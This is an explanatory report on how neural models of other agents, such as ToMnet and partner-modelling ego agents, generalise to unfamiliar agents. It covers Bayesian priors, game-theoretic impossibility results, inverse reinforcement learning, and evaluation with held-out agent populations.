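# How well learned models of other agents generalise to unfamiliar agents

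## What is a learned model of other agents, and when is an agent unfamiliar to it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. When several agents share an environment, like cars at a junction, the right action for one depends on what the others are about to do, so researchers have long built agents that predict one another. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys this work and defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or current goal. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the function simply uses the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the probabilities of its next action.

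Unlike a tally, which starts from nothing with every new opponent, a neural network can use experience from earlier ones. Researchers let it watch or play with a large set of agents, called the training population, and adjust its weights until it predicts or plays well on that set. How well it then performs with an agent from outside the set is an open question each time. The network can be an observer, which only watches the other agent and predicts its behaviour, or an ego agent, which acts in the same environment as the other agent's partner or opponent.

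### ToMnet, a network that watches

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, the founding design for an observer. The name comes from "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The agents in the paper move through mazes of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. When an agent steps onto an object, it consumes the object and the episode (one run through one maze) ends. Formally, an agent consists of what it can observe, a reward function, a discount factor (how much less a later reward counts) and a policy. The maze supplies only the states, the possible moves and their effects. Because each agent has its own reward function, two agents in the same maze can head for different objects.

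For each training example, the experimenters pick one agent from the population and run it through a few mazes. The observer receives these past episodes unlabelled. Then the same agent enters a new maze, and at some point in the episode the observer must predict what comes next. In these experiments, the observer's input includes the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's reward function, policy or identity.

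Three networks share the work. The character net turns each past episode τ into a vector, one episode at a time, and adds the vectors up:

c = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

The sum c, the character embedding, has the same size however many episodes there were, and is zero if there were none. In their simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used a recurrent network instead of the sum. The mental-state net reads c and the current episode up to the present step, and produces a second embedding, m. The two embeddings are separate because a taste for blue objects lasts from maze to maze, while what an agent has already seen matters only in the current maze. For example, an agent with a narrow field of view may have passed the blue object ten steps ago, and only its path so far shows this.

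The prediction net takes c, m and the current state of the maze as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move (up, down, left, right, stay) and, for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. It also outputs a map of the squares the agent will visit, in which a visit k steps ahead has weight γᵏ for some γ below 1, so earlier visits count more. Training adjusts all three networks together to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move the agent made, plus matching penalties for the objects and the map. Nobody specifies what a "character" should contain, so the character net learns to keep whatever improves the predictions.

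This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. One set of weights has to serve every agent in the population, so memorising any single agent does not help much, and the training rewards a procedure for reading a few episodes and adjusting. Bayesian statistics describes what the procedure should converge to. Write z for everything that distinguishes one agent from another, D for the observed episodes, x for the current state and a for the next action. The prediction with the lowest average penalty over the training population is

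P(a | x, D) = ∫ P(a | x, z) P(z | D) dz, where P(z | D) ∝ P(D | z) P(z)

Here the prior, P(z), is how common each type of agent is in training, and the posterior, P(z | D), is how probable each type is given the episodes in D. ToMnet computes neither explicitly, but its weights serve as the prior and its embedding c serves as the posterior. When there are no past episodes, c is zero and the prediction can depend only on the weights and the current maze, so the weights must encode what the agents in the population have in common. When there are past episodes, c shifts the prediction towards the particular agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the trained network came close to the exact Bayesian answer on agents with random policies.

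The difficulty with unfamiliar agents begins in the formula, where P(z) describes only the training population and no term of the penalty concerns an agent from outside it. The quick adjustment to a new agent also depends on extensive earlier training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, relay the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would have to take in 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to receive as many by that age.

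### Models inside a policy

In most uses, an agent that models others also affects what they do. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) applies the design to a team, where the predicting network is itself one of the players and has only its own partial observations. The network needs its own agent's goals as an extra input, because what teammates do depends partly on what that agent does.

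ToMCAT has a separate part that outputs predictions, which makes it an explicit model. The alternative is to train an ego agent with many partners and reward it only for results, without requiring it to output predictions. If the best action depends on the partner, the policy has to infer something about the partner to score well. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. An explicit model is easier to inspect and can be attached to a different planner, while an implicit one may benefit from predicting and choosing actions in a single process.

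Researchers usually study implicit models in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks in a small kitchen gather ingredients, cook soup and earn a shared reward for the soups they serve. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and others push them to pass items to each other, so the score depends heavily on how they divide the work.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an ego agent in this game with partners who were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and fast or slow at serving. The ego agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. Its network was recurrent, meaning that it kept a memory and updated it at every step, and it was trained on the game's reward. The researchers then tried to recover the partner's speeds from that memory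 using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict one quantity from a network's internal state. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but they improved as play went on. In a second version the ego agent met the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. Its memory then held much less information about their speeds, less even than that of an agent trained with a single partner.

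So an implicit model may cover only the partner traits that affected the reward during training. The researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same partners, in different episodes. The probe result therefore shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network stores it in the same form for every new partner.

An ego agent can play well with an unfamiliar agent without predicting it accurately, and accurate predictions don't guarantee good play. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) separates the two abilities. Literal theory of mind is accuracy in predicting what the other agent does. Functional theory of mind is measured by regret, which is the reward of the best possible response to that agent minus the reward earned, summed over the interaction. In one experiment, language models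 played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent correctly 96.8% of the time but earned 0.97 points per round less than the best response would have. The shortfall would have been 1.0 with random play and 0.05 if the model had acted on its own predictions.

*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of coordination between agents in a simulated environment, shows a similar gap. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed 6.7% of the tasks. A model can also fail hard tasks for other reasons, such as poor planning.

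Tests of ego agents are more likely to mislead when an agent plays well without predicting well. Riemer and colleagues offer a way to check for this. Their method draws two other agents at random, works out the best response to one, and plays it against the other. In rock, paper, scissors against opponents that each always make the same choice, that response wins a third of the time, ties (a regret of 1) a third of the time and loses (a regret of 2) a third of the time, so the expected regret is 1.0 per round. A player therefore has to tell its opponents apart to do well. In a game where the expected regret is close to zero, the same strategy works well against every opponent, so a high score is no evidence that the player has a model of them.

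### Partners from another training run

The agents in training often come from self-play, in which a single learning process controls all the players and improves them together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how agents trained this way can fail with partners from other training runs. Two players each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they earn 1 point, except that one particular lever gives only 0.9. If they pick different levers, they earn nothing. Self-play learns to pick one of the nine 1-point levers and scores 1.0, but which of the nine it picks varies by chance from run to run. Two agents from separate runs therefore match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11, though they could have scored 0.9 by both picking the 0.9-point lever.

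Pairing agents from separate training runs in this way is called cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well in cross-play, which means cooperating with a new partner without further training. In Hu and colleagues' version, the designers agree beforehand only on a learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into a policy, and then each trains an agent separately. Each agent's partner is therefore unfamiliar but was trained with the same learning rule.

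*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating with teammates without prior coordination. The ego agent has no control over its teammates' policies and can assume only that they are able to contribute and share the common objective. They may also have private aims, provided these don't conflict with the shared one. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical. Hu and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether there is time to learn. Ad hoc teamwork usually allows an agent to learn about its partner during play, while zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update the policy. This distinction is less sharp than it seems, because a fixed policy that takes the game's history as input can behave quite differently late in an episode than at the start.

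The risk is different in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy keeps its guaranteed result against any opponent but doesn't take full advantage of weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing at random only breaks even on average against an opponent that always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win every time.

### Four degrees of unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar" covers very different distances from the training population, and test results mean little until one knows which distance the testers chose.

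The mildest case of unfamiliarity is a new individual of a known kind. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. Both sets contained the same three kinds of agent with the same four favourite objects, but the test agents came from networks trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and chance events. The researchers also kept only the better-scoring networks of each kind and produced the four preferences by swapping the object colours in the input of networks they had already trained, which made the two sets even more alike.

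The next kind of unfamiliar agent has a known trait with a new value. Mon-Williams and colleagues set a partner's speed by its cooldown, the number of time steps between its actions on a job. They trained on cooldowns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and tested on 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The network can interpolate to 8, which lies between trained values, but has to extrapolate to 0 and 10, which lie outside the trained range. Cooldowns of 2 and 3 were already in the training set, so an average over all the test partners mixes familiar values with interpolation and extrapolation.

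A new kind of agent differs in something that did not vary in training, such as the method that produced it. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training algorithm, where only the seed changes, from cross-play between algorithms. Cross-play within one algorithm is easy to run, but it doesn't show how well an agent will do with partners from other sources. Whether an agent is a new kind or just has a new value of something that did vary in training depends partly on how it is described. For an observer trained on sighted agents, a blind agent can be described as a new kind or as an agent whose field of view is zero.

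The hardest case is an agent that learns during the interaction. A partner that always steps aside when someone approaches is not learning, because its reactions are part of a fixed policy. Albrecht and Stone's example of a learning agent is one that builds models of the other agents and bases its decisions on those models. Such an agent's future behaviour depends on what the ego agent does now, so predicting it requires modelling its learning rule as well as its current policy. ToMnet rests on the assumption that an agent carries no hidden state from one episode to the next, and its character net sums past episodes without regard to their order. An agent that went from clumsy to skilled would therefore get the same embedding as one that went through the same episodes in reverse, although the first should be predicted to handle the next maze skilfully and the second clumsily.

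## Why can a model trained on some agents predict a stranger at all?

A network can predict an unfamiliar agent when that agent has something in common with the training population and its first actions reveal how it differs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents that earned rewards for consuming objects and planned the best route to them. Even with no observations of a new agent, ToMnet predicted its actions better than chance, because all such agents behave alike in some places. For example, they walk out of corners, and they take an object if it is the only one within reach. If an agent can reach all four objects, ToMnet needs observations of its behaviour to predict which one it will choose.

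How much a few actions reveal about an agent depends on the prior, P(z) in the formula above. This is easiest to see in the experiment with random agents, where the right answer can be calculated by hand.

### What one action reveals

Each random agent chooses among five moves with fixed probabilities, wherever it is in the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1. Its one parameter, α, controls how even the numbers tend to be. At α = 0.01, a single move usually gets nearly all the probability, so one agent almost always goes left and another almost always goes up. At α = 3, most agents mix all five moves. The researchers call the agents drawn with one value of α a species. For each species, they drew 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them. Each network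 received up to ten past episodes of an agent, each cut down to a single move, and predicted the agent's first move in a new maze.

For this population the Bayesian prediction has a simple form. If the observer has seen N moves, and n of them were the move a, then

P(next move is a) = (α + n) / (5α + N)

The prior therefore acts like 5α imaginary observations spread evenly over the five moves. That is 0.05 of an observation at α = 0.01 and 15 at α = 3. Suppose a new agent goes left once. A model with the α = 0.01 prior predicts another left move with probability 1.01/1.05, or 0.96. A model with the α = 3 prior predicts it with probability 4/16, or 0.25. The trained ToMnets came close to these exact Bayesian answers.

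Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each ToMnet on the other species, again after a single past move. Each predicted new agents from its own species better than agents from the other. The formula shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the expected log loss on the second move, which is the average of the negative-logarithm penalty used to train ToMnet. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and lower is better.

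| Model's prior | Probability of a repeat | Probability of each other move | Loss on α = 0.01 agents | Loss on α = 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| α = 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Half of each | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| None (uniform guess) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

On agents from the α = 3 species, the α = 0.01 model does much worse than random guessing. It gives a probability of less than 1% to each move it has not yet observed, but the agent makes one of those moves three times out of four. The α = 3 model makes smaller errors at first on α = 0.01 agents, but they can take longer to correct. If an agent always goes left, the α = 3 model needs 105 lefts in a row before it gives the next one a probability of 0.9.

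A prior that covers both species avoids most of this loss. The first move gives no evidence about the species, because every move is equally likely to come first in both. A second move that differs from the first raises the weight on α = 3 from 0.5 to about 0.95, and a repeat lowers it to about 0.21. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one ToMnet on both species, and it learned to make this kind of inference about both the species and the individual.

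A badly weighted prior can add only a limited amount of loss if it gives the right hypothesis some weight. If that weight is w, the model gives any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the right hypothesis gives it. The model's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the right hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. For the half-and-half prior, this limit is 0.69 nats. Even the α = 0.01 model eventually recovers, because its prior covers every combination of move probabilities, though some very thinly. When it predicts an α = 3 agent over an unlimited number of moves, the model's expected excess loss adds up to about 15.6 nats.

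### Behaviour outside the support

If an agent strictly alternates between left and right, its next move is certain. But after 100 moves, every model in the table except the uniform guess has counted 50 lefts and 50 rights, and gives each a probability of roughly one half, as it still does after 1,000 moves. The correct move never gets a probability above one half, so each model loses at least 0.69 nats on every move and its total loss grows without limit. Mixing the two species does not help, because both halves of the mixture make the same mistake.

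The model fails to predict the alternating policy because every agent in its training population chooses each move without regard to its earlier moves. The order of moves therefore carries no information in training, and the best predictor for that population ignores it. The prior gives the alternating policy zero probability, which puts it outside the prior's support. More observations can shift probability between behaviours inside the support, but they cannot add a new one.

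A prior over a wider class of policies fixes this. One could apply the same formula separately to the moves that follow a left and the moves that follow a right. With α = 0.01, this model would give the correct move a probability of 0.96 after each switch has occurred only once.

In a short test, a badly weighted prior can look like the more serious problem, because it can produce a loss of 3.50 nats on a single move, while the loss on the alternating agent is soon only about 0.69 nats. A tester can distinguish the two problems only by giving the model more observations and checking whether its excess loss approaches zero.

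### When the stranger is also predicting

Game theorists have studied a harder version of this question, in which the players try to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who play the same game together infinitely many times. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, which cover the whole repeated game and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, know their own payoffs and maximise their expected payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, their predictions of future play become accurate. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

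"Compatible" here means absolutely continuous, so any event with positive probability under the true strategies must also have positive probability under the player's beliefs. This holds if each player gives some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition economists call a grain of truth. The alternating agent violates absolute continuity. It alternates forever with probability 1, but under the Dirichlet models the probability of this is 0, because it is the product of infinitely many numbers below one half.

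The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that goes left with probability exactly 0.3 also violates it, because a Dirichlet prior gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.3. The models still learn to predict this agent, because they give positive probability to every range of values around 0.3.

In Kalai and Lehrer's result, predictions become accurate only for the course that play takes. An ego agent can therefore remain wrong indefinitely about how its opponent would respond to an action that the ego agent never tries.

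Starting with very broad beliefs does not guarantee that the condition is met, because no beliefs are broad enough to cover every opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof. For any rule that predicts whether an opponent will go left or right next, we can construct an opponent that goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and goes right otherwise. The rule is then wrong by at least one half in every round. This opponent's strategy is a fixed function of the history of play, so it doesn't need access to the predictor's thoughts, and the proof applies to an observer as well as to a player.

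Such a contrary opponent may never turn up in practice, but Nachbar's main theorem concerns more ordinary opponents, who simply optimise. He supposes that each player regards some set of strategies as conventional, such as all those that a program below a certain length can carry out. The set must be neutral, which means roughly that it does not depend on the payoffs, treats the two players and their actions alike, and includes trivial variants of its strategies. It must also contain some strategies that do not randomise. Nachbar then requires that players can learn to predict any pair of conventional strategies, and that each has a conventional strategy that is a best response to their beliefs. He proves that no beliefs satisfy both conditions if neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other) and both are impatient enough. In many games, including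 rock-paper-scissors, this holds however patient the players are.

His example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and assigns some probability to each strategy. A player with these beliefs can learn to predict any of the three strategies. But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who expects to learn the opponent's habit should exploit it. One optimal strategy is to watch the opponent's first move and then always play the side that beats it.

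That strategy is not among the three that the opponent considers possible. Say both players open with heads. The player who wants a match stays on heads, and the one who wants a mismatch switches to tails for good. The player on heads has now seen a head followed by a tail, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. That player goes on predicting a fair coin and loses every round.

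Adding more complicated strategies to the beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. In its sharpest form, given in the published version of the paper (Nachbar, 1997), the result is that each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the theorem to more general conditions on beliefs.

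Nachbar claims only that broad beliefs do not rule out failures of prediction, not that such failures are likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that the theorem's learning requirement is too strong, because play can reach equilibrium if the players are able to learn optimal strategies, even if they cannot learn every conventional one. Norman shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players do best by matching each other.

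This is encouraging for cooperative settings, but it shows only that learning is possible. Nachbar also describes a version of the pennies game in which both players win when the coins match. With the same three beliefs as before, one player may open with heads and the other with tails. Each then switches to the side the other showed, so the coins fail to match again. Each player now believes the other is flipping a fair coin, against which every choice is equally good. Neither has a reason to change, so they can keep failing to match forever.

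Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a negative result that holds for any beliefs and learning rules. They start with a two-player zero-sum game like matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. They then change each payoff once, by a small random amount, before play begins. Each player knows their own payoffs and the distribution of the other's, and learns about the other only from the actions they see. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not go to zero.

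The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If each player were certain to play a particular side and each predicted the other correctly, one of them would be choosing the losing side, which no rational player does. So if both players predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If that player expects the opponent to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, the payoffs must satisfy one exact equation containing that number. Only finitely many histories can have occurred by any given round, so there are only finitely many such equations, and the probability that payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy any of them is zero. Most of the paper extends this argument to players who plan ahead.

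The proof depends on exact rationality. It does not cover players who also randomise when two actions are nearly equal in value, and trained networks are not exactly rational. Foster and Young also point out that the difficulty applies to the players themselves. An outside observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour. In fictitious play on matching pennies, for example, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium.

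The results do not rule out predicting a stranger whose policy is fixed and lies within the support of the training distribution. They do show that training on agents that never model others prepares a model poorly for an opponent that does. This report discusses that case together with agents that learn during the interaction.

### What behaviour leaves open

An observer may predict what an agent will do without knowing what the agent wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is impossible without assumptions about how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality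 and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and has to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

Any reward function will do. For whatever R one likes, there is a planner that maps R to π, for example the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs, all of which reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
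- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits the agent's policy π can also produce π, and a few more lines turn π into one of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are always close to the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues R from one that aims for the opposite of R but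 always does the reverse of what would achieve it.

The theorem holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because program length depends on the language and one could devise a language in which the intended pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that the pair people would accept as a description of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Yet people do judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational that did not come from observation alone.

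The ambiguity is often harmless for prediction, because an agent with both signs reversed does exactly what the original agent does. It matters when someone wants to help the agent, or to know what it would do with a bias corrected. It also matters when an observer has to extrapolate, because the pair with the zero reward only lists what the agent does in each known situation and gives no prediction for a new one.

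ToMnet avoids the problem because it learns the missing assumption from its training population. In the experiments with goals, all the agents planned optimally, so their choices revealed their rewards. Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a much higher penalty per step, 0.5 instead of 0.01, which made them generally take the nearest object. ToMnet could often tell the two groups apart from one episode. After seeing an agent make a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for orange again wherever it started. After seeing an agent take the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would go to a nearby object next time. But if a stranger makes a detour because it has forgotten where things are, an observer trained only on optimal planners is likely to treat the detour as evidence of a preference.

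### Recognising members or inferring traits

So far this section has treated the prior as the distribution from which the experimenters drew their agents. But the network trains on a finite list, such as 1,000 agents of one species. A network that minimised its training penalty perfectly would therefore treat every stranger as one of those 1,000. It would work out which training agents the stranger resembles and predict what they would do. A network that had learned to infer traits would instead estimate the stranger's own move probabilities, even if no training agent shares them.

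The random-agent experiment can hardly distinguish the two. Because the five probabilities add up to 1, only four can vary freely, and 1,000 agents cover that space fairly well. Ten observed moves also leave a great deal of uncertainty about the agent, so a network that only recognised agents from its training set would average over many of them and make nearly the same prediction.

The distinction is much clearer in an experiment without agents. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on linear regression. Each task is defined by a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The network is given up to 16 examples, each an input x with a target y equal to w·x plus some noise, and predicts each target from the examples before it.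 This is in-context learning, because the network's weights stay fixed throughout. The hidden vector corresponds to an agent's character, and the examples correspond to its past behaviour.

The researchers drew a list of M vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained only on those, and tested on new vectors from the same Gaussian. For each approach they could write down the best possible estimate of w. A network that recognises members should use

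ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M

where the weight pᵢ is the probability, given the examples, that the task is training vector wᵢ. A network that infers the vector itself should use ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs so far, y the targets, σ² is the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. The list of training vectors does not appear in this second formula at all.

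With up to about 64 training vectors, the networks matched the member estimate, so they predicted optimally on those vectors but poorly on new ones. With more training vectors, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression and were much better on new vectors than the member estimate's. This left their training loss above the lowest possible value, but a network that reached that value would have generalised worse.

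When the number of vectors was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), training on more examples per vector pushed the network towards the member estimate, while above the threshold it pushed the network towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tracked a smaller network during training, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹². For most numbers of vectors below that threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so stopping early would have given better predictions for new vectors.

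The researchers also tested whether the network had only memorised the list of training vectors imprecisely, with the imprecision happening to help. They replaced each training vector in the member estimate with a small cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified estimate. They then tested vectors halfway between two training vectors. A network trained on 32 vectors did no better there than the member estimate, while one trained on 2¹⁵ did as well as ridge regression.

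The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ to about 2¹⁶ when the vectors grew from 8 to 32 numbers, a slow rise compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible vectors. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse overall.

The analogy suggests that a network can learn to infer traits from a finite population, even if the population doesn't contain someone close to every possible stranger, but it gives no estimate of how many agents that takes. A regression task is also far simpler than an agent and never reacts to being predicted. Its new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors, so they correspond to the mildest degree of unfamiliarity, a new individual of a known kind. Experiments that vary the size and variety of the population are needed to test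 whether larger or more varied populations have a similar effect with real agents.

The regression results show how a test can be misleading. Raventós and colleagues tested the networks on the training vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so the networks could not simply repeat remembered answers. The networks trained on few vectors scored optimally on this test but still failed on new vectors. Similarly, a model of other agents can do well on new episodes with its training agents but be unable to predict anyone else.

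## How is performance with unfamiliar agents measured?

Testers have to separate results with training agents from results with held-out agents. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual terms in *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs*. They draw a graph with a node for each agent and a line between any two that have played each other. Suppose Alice and Emily played each other in training. Predicting another match between them tests weak generalisation. Predicting a match between Alice and Bob, who were both in training but never played each other, tests intermediate generalisation. The test of strong generalisation uses two agents, Charlie and Davis, who join after training. The model receives a few of their matches with the training agents and then has to predict a match between Charlie and Davis.

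Researchers have used the terms "weak" and "strong" generalisation loosely from the start. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) uses "weak" for new pairings of training agents. Most later work needs to distinguish only weak generalisation, to new episodes with training agents, from strong generalisation, to held-out agents.

The second paper shows that testing with familiar agents reveals little about performance with unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, a speaker sends a short binary message to a listener, who moves towards one of three landmarks. Grover and colleagues compared four ways of training the speaker. With the listeners used in training, average rewards were almost the same, between −11.77 and −11.66, where closer to zero is better. With listeners not used in training, they ranged from −18.99 to −17.20. The speaker that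 had no model of its listener scored best with the training listeners but worst with the new ones.

In *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020) found a similar split between methods. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress data into a short, partly random code and to reconstruct the data from it. Here the code describes another agent's behaviour and serves as an extra input to the ego agent's policy. For each of four small games, they prepared ten sets of other agents with fixed policies, five for training and five for testing. One of their two designs uses the other agents' observations and actions during play, while the second uses only the ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards.

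The design with more information scored higher in all four games with training agents, but with held-out agents it did poorly in the two games that depend on messages, as did Grover and colleagues' method. The held-out speakers in those games used different messages for the same colours. In the other two games, the held-out agents differed from the training agents only in their random seeds, so they were probably less unfamiliar than the held-out speakers. Papoudakis and Albrecht also tuned each method's settings on training agents, which favours settings that fit those agents closely. Grover and colleagues avoided this by setting aside a third group of agents for tuning.

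### Splitting a pool of agents many times

The result of a test with five held-out agents depends heavily on which five are chosen. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reduced this dependence by splitting a larger pool into training and held-out agents 50 times. The pool contains 43 hand-written programs from two competitions in the early 2000s. One always plays rock, another plays whatever beats its opponent's last move, and the strongest run many predictors at once and follow whichever has worked best. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

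The researchers trained a recurrent ego agent by reinforcement learning against a randomly drawn bot in each match. The agent averaged about 220 points per match when trained and tested on all 43 bots, but 120 to 130 when trained on 33 bots and tested on the other 10.

The repeated splits matter because the bots differ so much. A single bot that always plays rock can add almost 100 points to the average over a test set of ten. Over 50 random splits, each bot is in the test set about 12 times, so the score is unlikely to have fallen because the held-out bots were harder to beat. The drop includes any effect of training on ten fewer bots. It also understates the difficulty of playing a truly unfamiliar bot, because several bots in the pool are related. For example, Greenberg, which won the second competition, is an extended version of the bot that won the first.

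Lanctot and colleagues then gave the network a second task, which was to name the bot it was facing. The training loss became

loss = (1 − ρ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + ρ × (identification loss)

where ρ sets the weight of the new task. The score on held-out bots rose with ρ. At the highest value tested, 0.5, the average gain over the course of training was 11 to 16 points per match, a small part of the 90 to 100 points lost. The network cannot name a held-out bot correctly, because that bot has no label in training. The extra task presumably helps by making the network pay attention to features that distinguish one opponent from another.

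In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an observer on games among 30 bots to predict the bots' moves, then tested it on the other 13. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Bot whose moves the observer predicts | Its opponent is a training bot | Its opponent is a held-out bot |
|---|---|---|
| Training bot | 69% | 67% |
| Held-out bot | 58% | 56% |

The observer's accuracy falls by about two percentage points when the target bot's opponent is unfamiliar, and by eleven or twelve when the target itself is unfamiliar. So the observer has learned something about how bots play in general, but a good part of its accuracy depends on familiarity with the particular bots.

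### Where the held-out agents come from

The easiest way to get unfamiliar agents is to rerun the same training algorithm with new random seeds. In *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two pools of self-play agents trained this way in Overcooked and found that they behaved much alike, so such partners are a mild test of generalisation.

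Testers can hold out a whole kind of agent instead, for example by splitting the agents by skill. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) trained a network to predict how much reward a policy would get. In the weak-generalisation test, the predictions were close to the true values. In the strong-generalisation test, the network was trained only on policies that performed poorly and tested on better ones. Its predictions were too low overall, an error that a random split of the same policies would have hidden.

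Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, measures how well agents perform with populations they never met in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) calls the physical environment, with its map, objects and rules, the substrate. A scenario combines a substrate with one of these unfamiliar populations, called the background population. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain a failure in the scenario. The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background population's returns.

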